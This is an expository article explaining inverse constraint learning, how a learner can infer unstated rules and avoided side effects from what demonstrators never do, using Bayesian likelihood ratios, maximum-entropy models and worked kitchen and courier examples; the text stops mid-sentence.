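# Inferring Unstated Constraints and Avoided Side Effects from What Demonstrators Never Do

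## Demonstrations, rewards and constraints

Inverse constraint learning uses recordings of someone doing a task to work out what that person was avoiding. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) introduces the problem with a kitchen example. If you asked a friend to make toast or clean the dishes, you would be surprised if they broke some of your plates, even though you never told them not to. The same unstated rule applies to both chores. A household robot given the same request starts without that rule, and Kim and colleagues argue that it is difficult to write down because such rules are hard to express mathematically and users forget to state what any human helper would have understood.

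The friend's conduct still gives some information about the rule. Tossing the plates into the sink would have saved time, but the friend set them down one by one. A learner that knows the reward for the chore can look for cases like this, where the person on the recording could have scored better by acting differently. Papers usually call that person the expert, but "demonstrator" is a safer word because the person may not be an expert. A demonstration is the recorded sequence of states and actions that the demonstrator produced.

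### Tasks as decision problems

Most of this work describes a task as a Markov decision process, the standard model for making a sequence of decisions. The model has a set of states (where the cook, the plates and the toaster are at a given moment), a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. It also has a distribution over starting states and a reward function r(s, a) that scores each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

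A trajectory ξ is one run through the model: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on up to a final time T. Its total reward is

R(ξ) = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

where the discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less when it lies below 1. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning is the search, usually by trial and error, for a policy with the highest expected total reward.

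The reward in these models normally covers only the stated task, so it can be called the "task reward", though many papers call it the "nominal reward". *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a designer who rewards a driving agent for short travel times. A human driver with the same instruction would still obey traffic rules and take care not to endanger passers-by, but the reward function contains no term for either.

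### Inverse reinforcement learning and the noisily optimal model

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell found that the answer is not unique, because a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. The degenerate case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

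Real demonstrators are also not optimal. They hesitate, take a wrong turning, or settle for a route that is nearly as good as the best. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a model of such behaviour on which much of the later work rests. With the parameter β that later papers write out, it reads

P(ξ) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z

Trajectories with equal reward have equal probability, and probability grows exponentially with reward. The partition function Z is the sum of exp(β R) over every trajectory the environment allows. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. It also makes each trajectory's probability depend on which other trajectories are in the sum, so removing a highly rewarding one makes all the rest more likely.

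β sets how closely the demonstrator sticks to the reward. Suppose only two routes exist, worth 10 and 9. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random, half and half. At β = 1 the better route has a probability of 73 per cent, and at β = 5 it has more than 99 per cent. Multiplying all rewards by five has the same effect as multiplying β by five, which is why many papers fold β into the reward and stop writing it.

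The exponential form comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Among all distributions over trajectories that match the average features of the demonstrations (miles of motorway, number of left turns), Ziebart and colleagues choose the one that adds no further preference. They tested the model on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. On trips excluded from the training data, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4 per cent for a prediction based on travel time alone. The model is still rough, since the overlap was below 90 per cent for 47 per cent of the trips.

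Another technical limit is that the formula is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues multiply in the transition probabilities and assume that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. That assumption is doubtful for someone who carries wet plates and slows down because they might slip.

### Hard constraints, soft constraints and side effects

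*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) defines a constraint as a set C of state–action pairs that may not occur in any trajectory. The set can consist of every action in a certain state, every use of a certain action, or every state–action pair with a certain feature, such as a plate in free fall. The paper's example is a general model of cars, with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road stays below 100 km/h because of the speed limit, and below 4 m/s² because of the limits of its engine. Both limits are constraints under this definition, although only the speed limit is a rule made by people.

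This is a hard constraint: no violation, ever. The more general form adds to the decision process a cost function c(s, a), never negative, and a budget ε, and requires that

E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ε

where the expectation runs over the trajectories that the policy produces. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, draw the line between hard and soft by the budget. If ε equals the lowest possible cost, normally zero, the constraint is hard. If ε is larger, the constraint is soft: single trajectories may exceed the budget so long as the average stays within it. "Never break a plate" is hard, and "break no more than one plate a year on average" is soft.

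A constraint differs from a penalty in the reward, which a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, stress this difference for an autonomous vehicle, which must avoid collisions entirely rather than just incur a penalty for them. Anwar and colleagues also consider only hard constraints, reasoning that safety rules and physical laws often take that form.

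A side effect is a change to the world that the task does not require and that people may mind. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) trace side effects to what an objective leaves out. An objective about one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that optimises it may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage. They suggest that the designer should have written something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) gives the example of an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, because the agent's model of the task left out details that seemed unrelated to moving boxes.

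Designers can easily miss side effects of this kind because the agent still completes the task. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, add that better sensors would not solve the problem, because a robot may detect a scratch it has made on a wall but have no information that anyone objects. Researchers have since studied the question in agents that run on language models. In *HarvestBench* (2026), the harm is killing animals, which the task instructions never mention, and the agent must use fuel to avoid it.

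Constraints and side effects overlap but are not the same. The broken plate is a side effect, and the rule against breaking plates is a constraint that would prevent it. But a speed limit restricts conduct that may have no lasting effect on the world, and there are many side effects that a demonstrator has never had occasion to avoid.

### The problem statement

Inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward. Inverse constraint learning takes the task reward as known and recovers the constraint. In the hard case, the learner has

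- a set D of demonstrations that obey the unknown constraint,
- the task reward r,
- usually a model or simulator of the environment in which the constraint is missing,

and it seeks a set C such that an agent that maximises r while staying out of C would behave as the demonstrations do. Most methods also need a family of candidate constraints to choose from.

Anwar and colleagues illustrate this with two bridges. The reward favours reaching a goal quickly, and the lower bridge is the shorter route. A lion occupies that bridge in the real world but is missing from the simulator. The demonstrator therefore takes the upper bridge and earns less reward than the lower one would give. A learner can conclude from this shortfall that the lower bridge is off limits, but it doesn't learn that the lion is the reason, so it can't tell when the lion has gone.

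Assuming that the reward is known helps because, as Liu and colleagues explain, many different pairs of reward and constraint fit the same demonstrations, and fixing one narrows the search for the other. Chou and colleagues make the same point about single movements. If both are unknown, a detour might avoid a penalty, or it might simply be what the demonstrator's true objective favours. The assumption is often reasonable. Anwar and colleagues observe that most reward functions have the form "do this task while not doing these other things", and that the task part is often easy to write. Where it is not, Scobee and Sastry suggest using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to learn the reward from earlier behaviour in the same place, before the constraint appeared.

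Even when the reward is known perfectly, demonstrations don't fully determine the constraint. Kim and colleagues point out that if two candidate constraints differ only on states the demonstrator never visits, the data can't distinguish them. Researchers disagree about what to aim for instead. Chou and colleagues try to recover the constraint itself, or at least a part of the forbidden set that they can guarantee. Kim and colleagues regard exact recovery as a misleading goal in realistic problems because it requires such strong assumptions. They aim for a policy at least as safe as the demonstrator's and at least as good at the task. That goal is sensible for a machine that will repeat the demonstrated task, but a machine with a new task may pass through the unvisited states and would then need to know which candidate is correct.

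Over time, methods have come to rely less on a known environment. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, distinguish two branches of the field. Constrained inverse optimal control, which comes from control engineering, uses the mathematical conditions that any locally optimal trajectory satisfies. It needs little data but typically assumes known equations of motion and a constraint of known shape. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning uses simulators and neural networks and makes fewer such assumptions, but it requires long exploration, during which the learner may violate the constraint it is trying to infer. Zhang and colleagues try to combine the two. They take the reward as given, learn the dynamics from the safe demonstrations alone, and use the learned model to generate higher-reward trajectories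 that need not be executed.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, start from the same kind of evidence, with observable rewards, unknown constraints and unobserved costs, and seek a safe policy directly.

### Why copying is not enough

A simpler approach is behaviour cloning, which trains the machine to do what the demonstrator did by fitting a map from states to actions, as in any supervised learning problem. Liu and colleagues note that small prediction errors take the learner into states that no demonstration covers, where it makes larger errors, and that the copied policy transfers badly to an environment with different dynamics.

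A deeper problem is that a copied policy treats all omissions alike. The friend who cleared the table broke no plates, but also never opened the window, went into the hall or used the top shelf. A copy can repeat all these omissions without harm as long as the chore stays the same. If the new chore is to fetch a bowl from the hall, the copy must go into the hall but still avoid breaking plates, and nothing in the policy distinguishes these two omissions. Kim and colleagues raise this objection to a method by Lindner and colleagues (2023), which treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and lets the learner only mix demonstrated trajectories. The method does not need to know the reward, but it may perform very badly on a new task.

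Some omissions come from the recording equipment. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) deals with competent people whose control interface forces them into slow, segmented movements. A robot without that interface need not move as slowly.

Anwar and colleagues tested this with a simulated walking robot called Ant, which earned reward for moving away from its starting point but was not allowed to enter a region behind it. They compared their constraint learner with a baseline adapted from a well-known imitation method, which they also gave the task reward. Both methods matched the demonstrator's performance on the original task. The researchers then applied the learned constraints to an Ant with two legs disabled and to a simple point-shaped robot rewarded for moving in a circle. Only the robots using the new method's constraints reached expert performance. Those using the baseline's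 constraints never entered the forbidden region, but they earned less reward than robots trained without any constraints. The baseline had evidently ruled out far too much, which didn't show in its results on the original task.

The result is narrower than the general argument because it concerns one forbidden region in a simulator and a baseline that the researchers built themselves. For the point robot, they also retrained the constraint on position coordinates alone, because the two bodies had little else in common. Someone who knew that position mattered had therefore already excluded many of the irrelevant omissions before the retraining.

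### Origins

The inverse problem in control theory dates back to Kalman in 1964. Robotics researchers inferred particular kinds of constraint from demonstrations well before the general problem had a name. Pardowitz, Zöllner and Dillmann worked on sequential constraints in 2005, and Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah on geometric ones in 2017. In 2018, Chou and colleagues posed the problem of learning a constraint shared across tasks, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues inferred logical task specifications from demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry introduced maximum-likelihood inference in a 2019 preprint, published at a conference in 2020. Anwar and colleagues circulated a neural version in 2020 and published it in 2021. McPherson and colleagues also published a version for environments with random outcomes in 2021. Kim and colleagues followed with multi-task work in 2023, and Quan and colleagues published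 a method for fixed datasets in 2024.

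## When an absence is evidence of a rule

All the methods in that history draw a conclusion from something the demonstrator did not do. They should find a rule behind the plates that the friend never tossed, and none behind the window that the friend never opened. What separates the two omissions is a set of background facts, which serve as the premises of the argument:

1. The learner knows what the demonstrator was trying to do.
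2. The demonstrator could have done the avoided act, and knew it.
3. The act would have served the task.
4. The demonstrator is competent, and so tends to do what serves the task.
5. No other explanation predicts the absence as well as a rule does.

If all five premises hold, a rule against the act becomes more likely, and sometimes very likely. The first four support the expectation that a person under no rule would have done the act at least some of the time. The fifth compares the rule with other possible explanations for the omission. The omission alone establishes none of these premises, so a learner has to get them from elsewhere, such as the task reward, a model of the kitchen or some knowledge of the person.

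### Other reasons for an omission

The friend left the window shut because opening it does nothing for the plates. The act is irrelevant, so the premise that it would have served the task is false. A learner who is wrong about the goal can mistake irrelevance for a rule. Suppose a driver who likes to look at the sea takes the coast road every Sunday and never the motorway. A learner who thinks the driver wants to arrive early will suspect a rule against motorways.

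The second premise is that the demonstrator had an opportunity, meaning that they could have done the act and knew it. Sometimes the situation never arises, as when a dinner guest doesn't feed the dog at the table because the dog spent the evening in the garden. Sometimes the person can't do the act. A short cook may leave the bowls on a crowded counter because he can't reach the top shelf. And sometimes the person doesn't know the act is possible, like a visitor who walks around the station each morning because nobody has told her about the underpass.

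Rarity is harder to spot because the first four premises can all be true. Suppose a guest makes ten cups of tea in a house with twelve mugs and never uses the green one, though it is within reach and holds tea as well as any other. The fifth premise still fails, because a guest who picked mugs at random would miss the green one in ten cups about 42 per cent of the time. Chance therefore explains the omission nearly as well as a rule would.

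Habit violates the premise about competence. A commuter may know about a faster train and still take their usual one for years. An observer who assumes the commuter chooses well each morning will look for a nonexistent reason to avoid the faster train.

### The likelihood ratio

How much an omission counts depends on how surprising it would be without the rule. Let H be the hypothesis that a rule forbids the act, and let A be the observation that the act appears in none of n demonstrations. Bayes' theorem, written in odds, is

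P(H | A) / P(not H | A) = [P(A | H) / P(A | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

The last factor is the odds on the rule before anyone looks at the demonstrations. The middle factor is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the absence is with the rule than without it.

Suppose that a demonstrator under no rule would do the act with probability q in each demonstration, independently of the others. The probability of one demonstration without the act is 1 − q, and the probability of n in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. If people always obey the rule, the absence is certain when the rule exists, so P(A | H) = 1. The ratio is therefore

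1 / (1 − q)ⁿ = (1 − q)⁻ⁿ

If a friend in a hurry would toss plates half the time when no rule forbids it, ten demonstrations without a tossed plate give a likelihood ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, in favour of a rule. A learner that initially gave the rule a probability of 1 per cent (odds of 1 to 99) would now give it about 91 per cent (odds of 1,024 to 99). Someone might stand a plate on the window sill only once in a hundred chores, so ten demonstrations without it give a ratio of about 1.1 and raise the probability of a rule against it from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent.

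Suppose there are 1,000 possible acts, and rules forbid 10 of them. If people do each of the other 990 in half of their chores, only about one of those will be missing from ten demonstrations by chance. About 11 acts will then be missing in total, 10 of them forbidden. If people do each of the 990 in only one chore out of a hundred, about 895 of them will be missing, so only 10 of the roughly 905 missing acts will be forbidden.

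| Chance q that a person under no rule does the act | Likelihood ratio after 10 demonstrations | Probability of the rule, starting from 1% | Demonstrations needed for a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 91% | 7 |
| 0.2 | 9.3 | 8.6% | 21 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 2.8% | 44 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 459 |

A likelihood ratio of 100 raises the probability of a rule from 1 per cent to only about 50 per cent. If q is the chance of seeing the act in one demonstration when no rule forbids it, and q is small, the ratio after n demonstrations without the act is close to exp(nq). Here nq is the number of times an observer would expect to see the act without a rule. An observer who expected to see it four or five times and never did has a ratio of about 100, whether there were 44 demonstrations or 459.

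When q differs between demonstrations, the ratio is the product of the factors 1/(1 − qᵢ). A single occasion on which almost anyone would have done the act, with q = 0.99, gives a ratio of 100. A demonstration with no opportunity for the act has q = 0 and contributes a factor of 1, so a thousand recordings of someone clearing a table with no plates on it add no evidence. The methods in the next section compute the equivalent of q from a model of the task.

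The starting probability matters just as much. Ten demonstrations at q = 0.01 raise a starting probability of 50 per cent to only about 52.5 per cent. Anyone who has lived in a house would give a rule against breaking plates a high probability before watching a single chore, so their confidence in the rule would come almost entirely from what they already knew. A learner without this background knowledge has to get nearly all of its confidence from the ratio.

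### Demonstrations that are not independent

The figure of 1,024 is correct only if the ten demonstrations are independent tests, and ten recordings of one person rarely are. In the extreme case, the friend decides once how to carry plates and then repeats the routine. The last nine recordings then add no evidence to the first, and the ratio is 2.

A less extreme case is more instructive. Let w be the probability that a demonstrator under no rule has some lasting reason never to do the act, such as a habit or a sore shoulder. Otherwise the demonstrator does it with probability q each time, as before. The probability of the absence without the rule becomes

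P(A | not H) = w + (1 − w)(1 − q)ⁿ

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero while the first stays the same, so the likelihood ratio can never exceed 1/w. With w = 0.1 and q = 0.5, ten demonstrations give a ratio of 9.9, compared with 1,024 under the simple formula, and a million demonstrations would give 10. If the rule's initial probability was 1 per cent, this evidence can't raise it above 9.2 per cent, however many times the friend washes up.

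Ten different people provide much stronger evidence. If each has an independent one-in-ten chance of such a quirk, each fails to toss a plate with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The ratio after one chore from each is 0.55⁻¹⁰, about 395, and the probability of the rule rises from 1 per cent to about 80. This holds only if the quirks are independent. If all ten people worked in the same kitchen and the sink was too far away to hit, they shared one lasting reason not to toss plates, and the ceiling applies again.

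### Two kinds of zero

Statisticians use a similar formula for count data. *A comparison of zero-inflated and hurdle models for modeling zero-inflated count data* describes studies that count how often people engage in some high-risk behaviour. Some participants are not at risk and can only score zero; these are structural zeros. Others are at risk but happened not to engage in the behaviour during the study; these are sampling zeros. A zero-inflated model treats the data as a mixture of the two groups and estimates the probability that a person belongs to each. The quantity w above corresponds to the structural share.

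An absence due to sampling needs different treatment from a structural one, as *An AIC-type information criterion evaluating theory-based hypotheses for contingency tables* explains for tables with empty cells. A cell that is empty through sampling could have held a positive count, but a structurally empty cell could not.

Rarity produces sampling zeros, which disappear with enough recordings of the same person in the same kitchen. Someone who rarely uses the green mug will eventually use it. Inability, ignorance and a complete lack of opportunity produce structural zeros for as long as they last. Irrelevance comes close, because people seldom do things that gain them nothing. A rule that people always obey also produces structural zeros. A statistical test for an excess of zeros can therefore rule out chance, but it can't show whether a person avoids an action because it is prohibited or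 because they have a sore shoulder. To tell these apart, the learner needs a different kind of demonstration, for instance from someone without the injury.

### What n opportunities without an event can rule out

A learner can also estimate how often the demonstrator does the act without deciding whether a rule forbids it. If the true rate is p per opportunity, the probability that the act never occurs in n independent opportunities is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if the act never occurs in n opportunities, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate runs from zero to about 3/n. For 300 opportunities, the upper limit is about 1 per cent. The approximation is rough when n is small. With ten opportunities, it gives an upper limit of 30 per cent, while the exact limit is 26 per cent.

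Medicine uses this "rule of three" for harms that nobody saw in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* finds it discussed in the medical literature as early as 1975 and notes that regulators call for it. It also warns that the figure can suggest a higher frequency than the true one. Ten chores without a tossed plate are compatible with a rate of 26 per cent, but they do not suggest that the friend tosses a plate in a quarter of chores. For other confidence levels, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* offers a more flexible formula. At 99 per cent the 3 becomes about 4.6, the same number of expected sightings that a likelihood ratio of 100 required.

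Before anyone calls a drug safe because no adverse events were recorded, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. Both questions apply in the kitchen. A camera pointed at the table will not show what happens at the sink, and n has to count opportunities rather than recorded chores. If the friend had a stack of plates next to the sink in only 12 of 300 recorded chores, the upper limit is about 22 per cent, not 1 per cent.

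If the learner's model of an unconstrained demonstrator puts q above the 3/n limit, the absence contradicts that model at the usual 5 per cent level, but this does not establish a rule. When q is right at the limit, the likelihood ratio is only 20, which raises the probability of a rule from 1 per cent to about 17 per cent. The contradiction could equally come from a wrong assumption about the demonstrator's goal or competence.

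### When people sometimes break the rule

So far we have assumed that people always obey the rule. Scobee and Sastry's method needs this too. It can learn a constraint only if every demonstration obeys it, and otherwise it may settle on a less restrictive set of constraints. In the formula, a single tossed plate makes P(A | H) zero for what the learner actually observed, which rules out the strict rule no matter how many careful chores the learner also sees.

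For people, a looser version is usually more realistic. Let δ be the probability that someone under the rule breaks it in a given demonstration. If the act never appears, the ratio is

[(1 − δ) / (1 − q)]ⁿ

With q = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, ten demonstrations without the act give a ratio of about 613 rather than 1,024, so the tolerance weakens the evidence only a little. It matters much more when the act does appear. If the act occurs in one of the ten demonstrations, one of the ten factors becomes δ/q, which is 0.1 here, and the ratio falls to about 32. The probability of a rule that began at 1 per cent then rises to about 25 per cent, whereas the strict version would put it at zero.

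Allowing for slips makes a rule harder to detect when q is small. If people free of the rule do the act once in a hundred chores, and people under the rule slip just as often, the ratio is 1 for any number of demonstrations. The rule might be real and sincerely held, but it doesn't change how often the act occurs.

### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" seems to rule out this way of reasoning. By that logic, a learner who has never seen the friend toss a plate in the kitchen only lacks evidence that the friend is free to do so, and can't treat that lack as evidence of a rule against it.

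Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses bear tracks to answer the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Tracks in the snow around a cabin are more probable if a bear has visited than if none has. Because the probabilities of finding tracks and finding none add up to one in either case, clean snow is more probable if no bear has come. Looking and finding no tracks therefore lowers the probability that a bear visited. The same reasoning applies in the kitchen, with freedom to toss plates in place of the bear and a tossed plate in place of the tracks. If people who are free to toss plates are even slightly more likely to do so than people under a rule against it, every chore without a tossed plate is some evidence for the rule.

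Stephens counts an absence as evidence only if somebody looked, because an observer who stays indoors will see no tracks whether or not a bear came. The observer must also use everything he knows. If a friend in the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, clean snow is equally probable whether or not a bear came, so it is not evidence. Similarly, if an editor deletes every recording that shows a tossed plate, the absence of tossed plates from a learner's data has a likelihood ratio of 1.

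That settles the direction of the evidence, but its size is more contentious. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, replies to the philosopher Elliott Sober, who reads the slogan charitably, as a claim that absent evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence. Their example is an expedition that looks for a fossil intermediate between two species and finds none. Strevens accepts that this counts to some degree against the intermediate form. How much it counts depends on the probability of finding no fossil if the form did exist, which in turn depends on where the animals lived, how often their remains fossilised and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Scientists who weigh these possibilities differently will get different answers, so Strevens concludes that the absence is only subjective evidence. He thinks that agreement on the direction is worthless without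 some agreement on the size, because nobody could say whether the form never existed or the search was too short.

Suppose the learner is unsure of q, the probability that a friend under no rule would toss plates during a chore, and gives equal weight to 0.5 and 0.01. Without a rule, the probability of ten chores with no tossed plates is then the average of 1/1,024 and 0.904, or about 0.45, so the likelihood ratio in favor of a rule is 2.2. Averaging the two values of q first gives q = 0.255 and a ratio of 19, which is far too high because ten chores with no tossed plates are themselves evidence for the lower value.

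Strevens also points out that if the expedition does find the fossil, everyone agrees that the form existed, whatever they thought of the odds of finding it. Likewise, one tossed plate is enough to show that there is no strictly obeyed rule against tossing them, whatever the value of q. But constraint learning relies mostly on absences, and what an absence shows depends on an estimate of q. Someone could measure q roughly, rather than guess it, by watching people clear away plastic plates and counting how often they toss them.

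Psychologists have reached similar conclusions about the "argument from ignorance", which logic textbooks list as a fallacy. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, hold that textbook examples, such as the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't, are "not unsound but simply weak". Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, compare arguments of this kind with the claim that a drug is not toxic because tests found no toxic effects. The drug argument is respectable because the tests have high sensitivity, which is the probability of detecting toxicity if it is there. The ghost argument is weak because people have little confidence in any test for ghosts and already doubted that ghosts exist. Ten demonstrations similarly test whether the demonstrator is free to do the act. The sensitivity of that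 test is 99.9 per cent at q = 0.5 and less than 10 per cent at q = 0.01.

Inferring that something exists from a lack of evidence can be reasonable, so that step isn't in itself the fault in the ghost argument. The inference to a rule takes the same step. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, illustrate this with an office picnic. The organiser is asked whether Smith is coming and answers that Smith hasn't said he isn't. That means nothing if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but if everyone has replied, Smith is coming. In between, confidence should rise with the share of replies. Philosophers call a body of information "epistemically closed" when it would contain the fact in question if the fact were true. The standard example is a railway timetable. If it doesn't list a stop at Hatfield, the train doesn't stop there. *Missing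 data as data* applies similar reasoning to crime reports, where no burglaries reported by 99 per cent of a population is stronger evidence than none reported by 10 per cent.

Demonstrations of household chores are much less complete than a timetable. A dozen recordings may show nearly everything an unconstrained person would do with a plate at the sink, but hardly anything that person would do with a ladder. A learner therefore has to judge closure separately for each act. If it assumes closure for the whole recording, it will infer many prohibitions that don't exist.

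Some philosophers doubt that closure or high expectation is always necessary. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* argues that certain arguments from ignorance are cogent even where the closure principle need not hold. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the view that an absence counts only when people strongly expected to find something, since researchers who study the distant past rarely have that expectation and appeal to absences anyway. Brewer argues that these appeals are warranted because they give researchers a scaffold for investigating related assumptions. This view fits weak omissions in the kitchen, such as an unused top shelf, which gives a learner little reason to believe in a rule but a reason to check whether the cook can reach. The likelihood ratio doesn't require high expectation on any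 one occasion either, since the absence of an act with q = 0.01 becomes conspicuous after several hundred real opportunities.

Stephens grants that the slogan is correct as a point of deductive logic, because no run of clean chores proves that a rule exists. Even a very high ratio leaves open which rule it is. "Don't toss plates", "don't toss anything breakable" and "don't make a noise in the kitchen" all forbid tossing plates, so the absence is certain under each. At q = 0.5, ten clean chores multiply the odds of each rule against no rule by 1,024, but they don't change the odds of the three rules relative to one another. To tell the rules apart, the learner has to look at what else the friend did, such as slamming a cupboard door.

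## Choosing the constraint that makes the demonstrations most likely

The likelihood ratio depends on q, the chance that a demonstrator would have done the act if no rule forbade it. Scobee and Sastry showed how to calculate q from a model of the task. Their learner uses a reward function, a map of states and actions, and the noisily optimal model to predict how often people would do each thing if there were no rule. It then ranks candidate constraints by how much each would raise the probability of the demonstrations.

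### How a constraint changes the likelihood

Scobee and Sastry look for the constraint set C that is most probable given the demonstrations D. They treat all candidates as equally probable beforehand, so by Bayes' theorem the most probable C is also the one that makes D most probable. For N independent demonstrations ξ₁ to ξ_N, that probability is

P(D | C) = (1 / Z(C)ᴺ) × ∏ᵢ exp(R(ξᵢ)) 1_C(ξᵢ)

The indicator 1_C(ξ) is 1 if the trajectory ξ obeys C and 0 otherwise. Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all trajectories that obey C, where the rewards already include β.

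The rewards and the demonstrations are fixed, so C can affect only the indicators and Z(C). If C forbids even one demonstrated trajectory, the likelihood is zero. If it forbids none of them, the likelihood depends on C only through Z(C), and a smaller Z(C) makes it higher. The best constraint therefore removes as much as possible from Z without forbidding any demonstrated trajectory.

Let m be the total probability, in the model without the constraint, of all the trajectories that C forbids. Then Z(C) is (1 − m) times the original Z, and

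P(D | C) / P(D | no constraint) = (1 − m)⁻ᴺ

This is the earlier ratio (1 − q)⁻ⁿ with m in place of q. In 2018, Chou and colleagues sampled trajectories with a higher reward than the demonstrated ones and suspected a constraint somewhere along them. Scobee and Sastry object that this leaves a set of possible constraints with no principled way to rank them. Ranking by m fills that gap and puts bans on states, actions and features on a single scale.

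### An example with three routes

Suppose a courier can reach a house through a courtyard in 2 minutes, along the street in 4 or around the park in 8, and the reward is minus the number of minutes. The exponentials of −2, −4 and −8 are 0.1353, 0.0183 and 0.0003, which add up to Z = 0.1540. Dividing each by Z shows that a courier under no rule would take the courtyard with probability 0.879, the street with probability 0.119 and the park with probability 0.002. In all ten recordings, the courier takes the street.

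| Forbidden routes | Z | Probability of the street | Likelihood of ten trips along the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1540 | 0.119 | 0.00000000057 |
| Courtyard | 0.0187 | 0.982 | 0.83 |
| Courtyard and park | 0.0183 | 1 | 1 |

Forbidding the courtyard multiplies the likelihood of the demonstrations by about 1.5 billion. Also forbidding the park multiplies it by only a further 1.2, because hardly anyone would have gone that way even if it were allowed.

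The figure of 1.5 billion again assumes independent recordings. If all ten trips repeat a single decision, the ratio is 8.3.

The result also depends on how careful the learner assumes the courier to be. If β is half as large, the three rewards become −1, −2 and −4. Forbidding the courtyard then multiplies the likelihood by only about 200,000, while forbidding the park as well multiplies it by 3.6 instead of 1.2. A less careful courier would sometimes have taken the park route, so the absence of any such trip is stronger evidence of a rule against it.

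### The trivial solution

In the table, the likelihood is highest when both unused routes are forbidden. Scobee and Sastry note that in any environment, if the learner may forbid any set of state–action pairs, the best choice is always to forbid every pair that doesn't appear in the demonstrations. In the kitchen, this would forbid opening the window, using the green mug and everything else the friend didn't do. Forbidding another unused pair can only raise the likelihood or leave it unchanged, so the likelihood alone never gives a reason to stop.

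The learner therefore needs a restricted set of candidates, which Scobee and Sastry call the hypothesis space. They discuss three ways to restrict it. A designer can supply a library of plausible constraints, such as sets of states from which a vehicle can't avoid a crash. The learner can penalize larger constraint sets, but it would then have to compare every combination of bans, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of states, actions and features. Scobee and Sastry adopt the third way, in which the learner considers bans on a single state, action or feature and adds them one at a time.

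A preference for few bans also helps when several constraints fit the same data. In an example by Liu and colleagues, constraints in the central row of a map explain why the demonstrator took extra steps, while constraints in the top and bottom rows barely affect the route. All of them fit the recording, but a learner that is penalized for each ban will choose the central row first.

A single ban can affect much of the map. If it removes every action in some state, nobody who obeys the constraint can pass through that state. When actions are deterministic, the learner must also remove the actions that lead to it. This may leave other states without actions, so Scobee and Sastry repeat the step until nothing changes.

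### Counting the trajectories that a ban would remove

A courier's three routes are easy to list, but even a small grid has far too many trajectories to list. To find m for every candidate, Scobee and Sastry adapt an algorithm by Ziebart and colleagues that calculates the expected number of visits to each state. The adaptation is necessary because a ban removes any trajectory that breaks it, whether once or many times. If half of all walkers pass through a doorway twice and the rest never do, the average is one visit per walker, but closing the doorway removes only half of the trajectories.

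The calculation begins at the final time and works backwards to find the policy of a noisily optimal demonstrator in the model without the ban. It then goes forwards in time with two quantities for each state s. D(s, t) is the share of trajectories that are in s at time t, and Φ(s, t) is the share that are in s at time t and have already touched the candidate feature. If taking action a in state s produces the feature, the trajectories that touch it for the first time there make up

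D(s, t) − Φ(s, t)

multiplied by the probability of choosing a. The algorithm adds these to the share that has already touched the feature and moves both shares on to the next states. At the final time, the sum of Φ over all states is m for that candidate.

Because Scobee and Sastry also define a feature for "was in this state" and another for "took this action", a single forward pass computes m for every candidate. The learner discards any candidate that a demonstration violates, then selects the remaining one with the largest m.

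### Adding constraints one at a time

One ban is often not enough, so the learner would ideally find the group of bans that together remove the most probability. This is a version of the maximum coverage problem, which has no known fast exact method. Scobee and Sastry use the standard greedy approach. They select the best single ban, recalculate the probabilities with that ban in force, and select again.

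This approach has a known guarantee. After i selections, the bans remove at least a fraction

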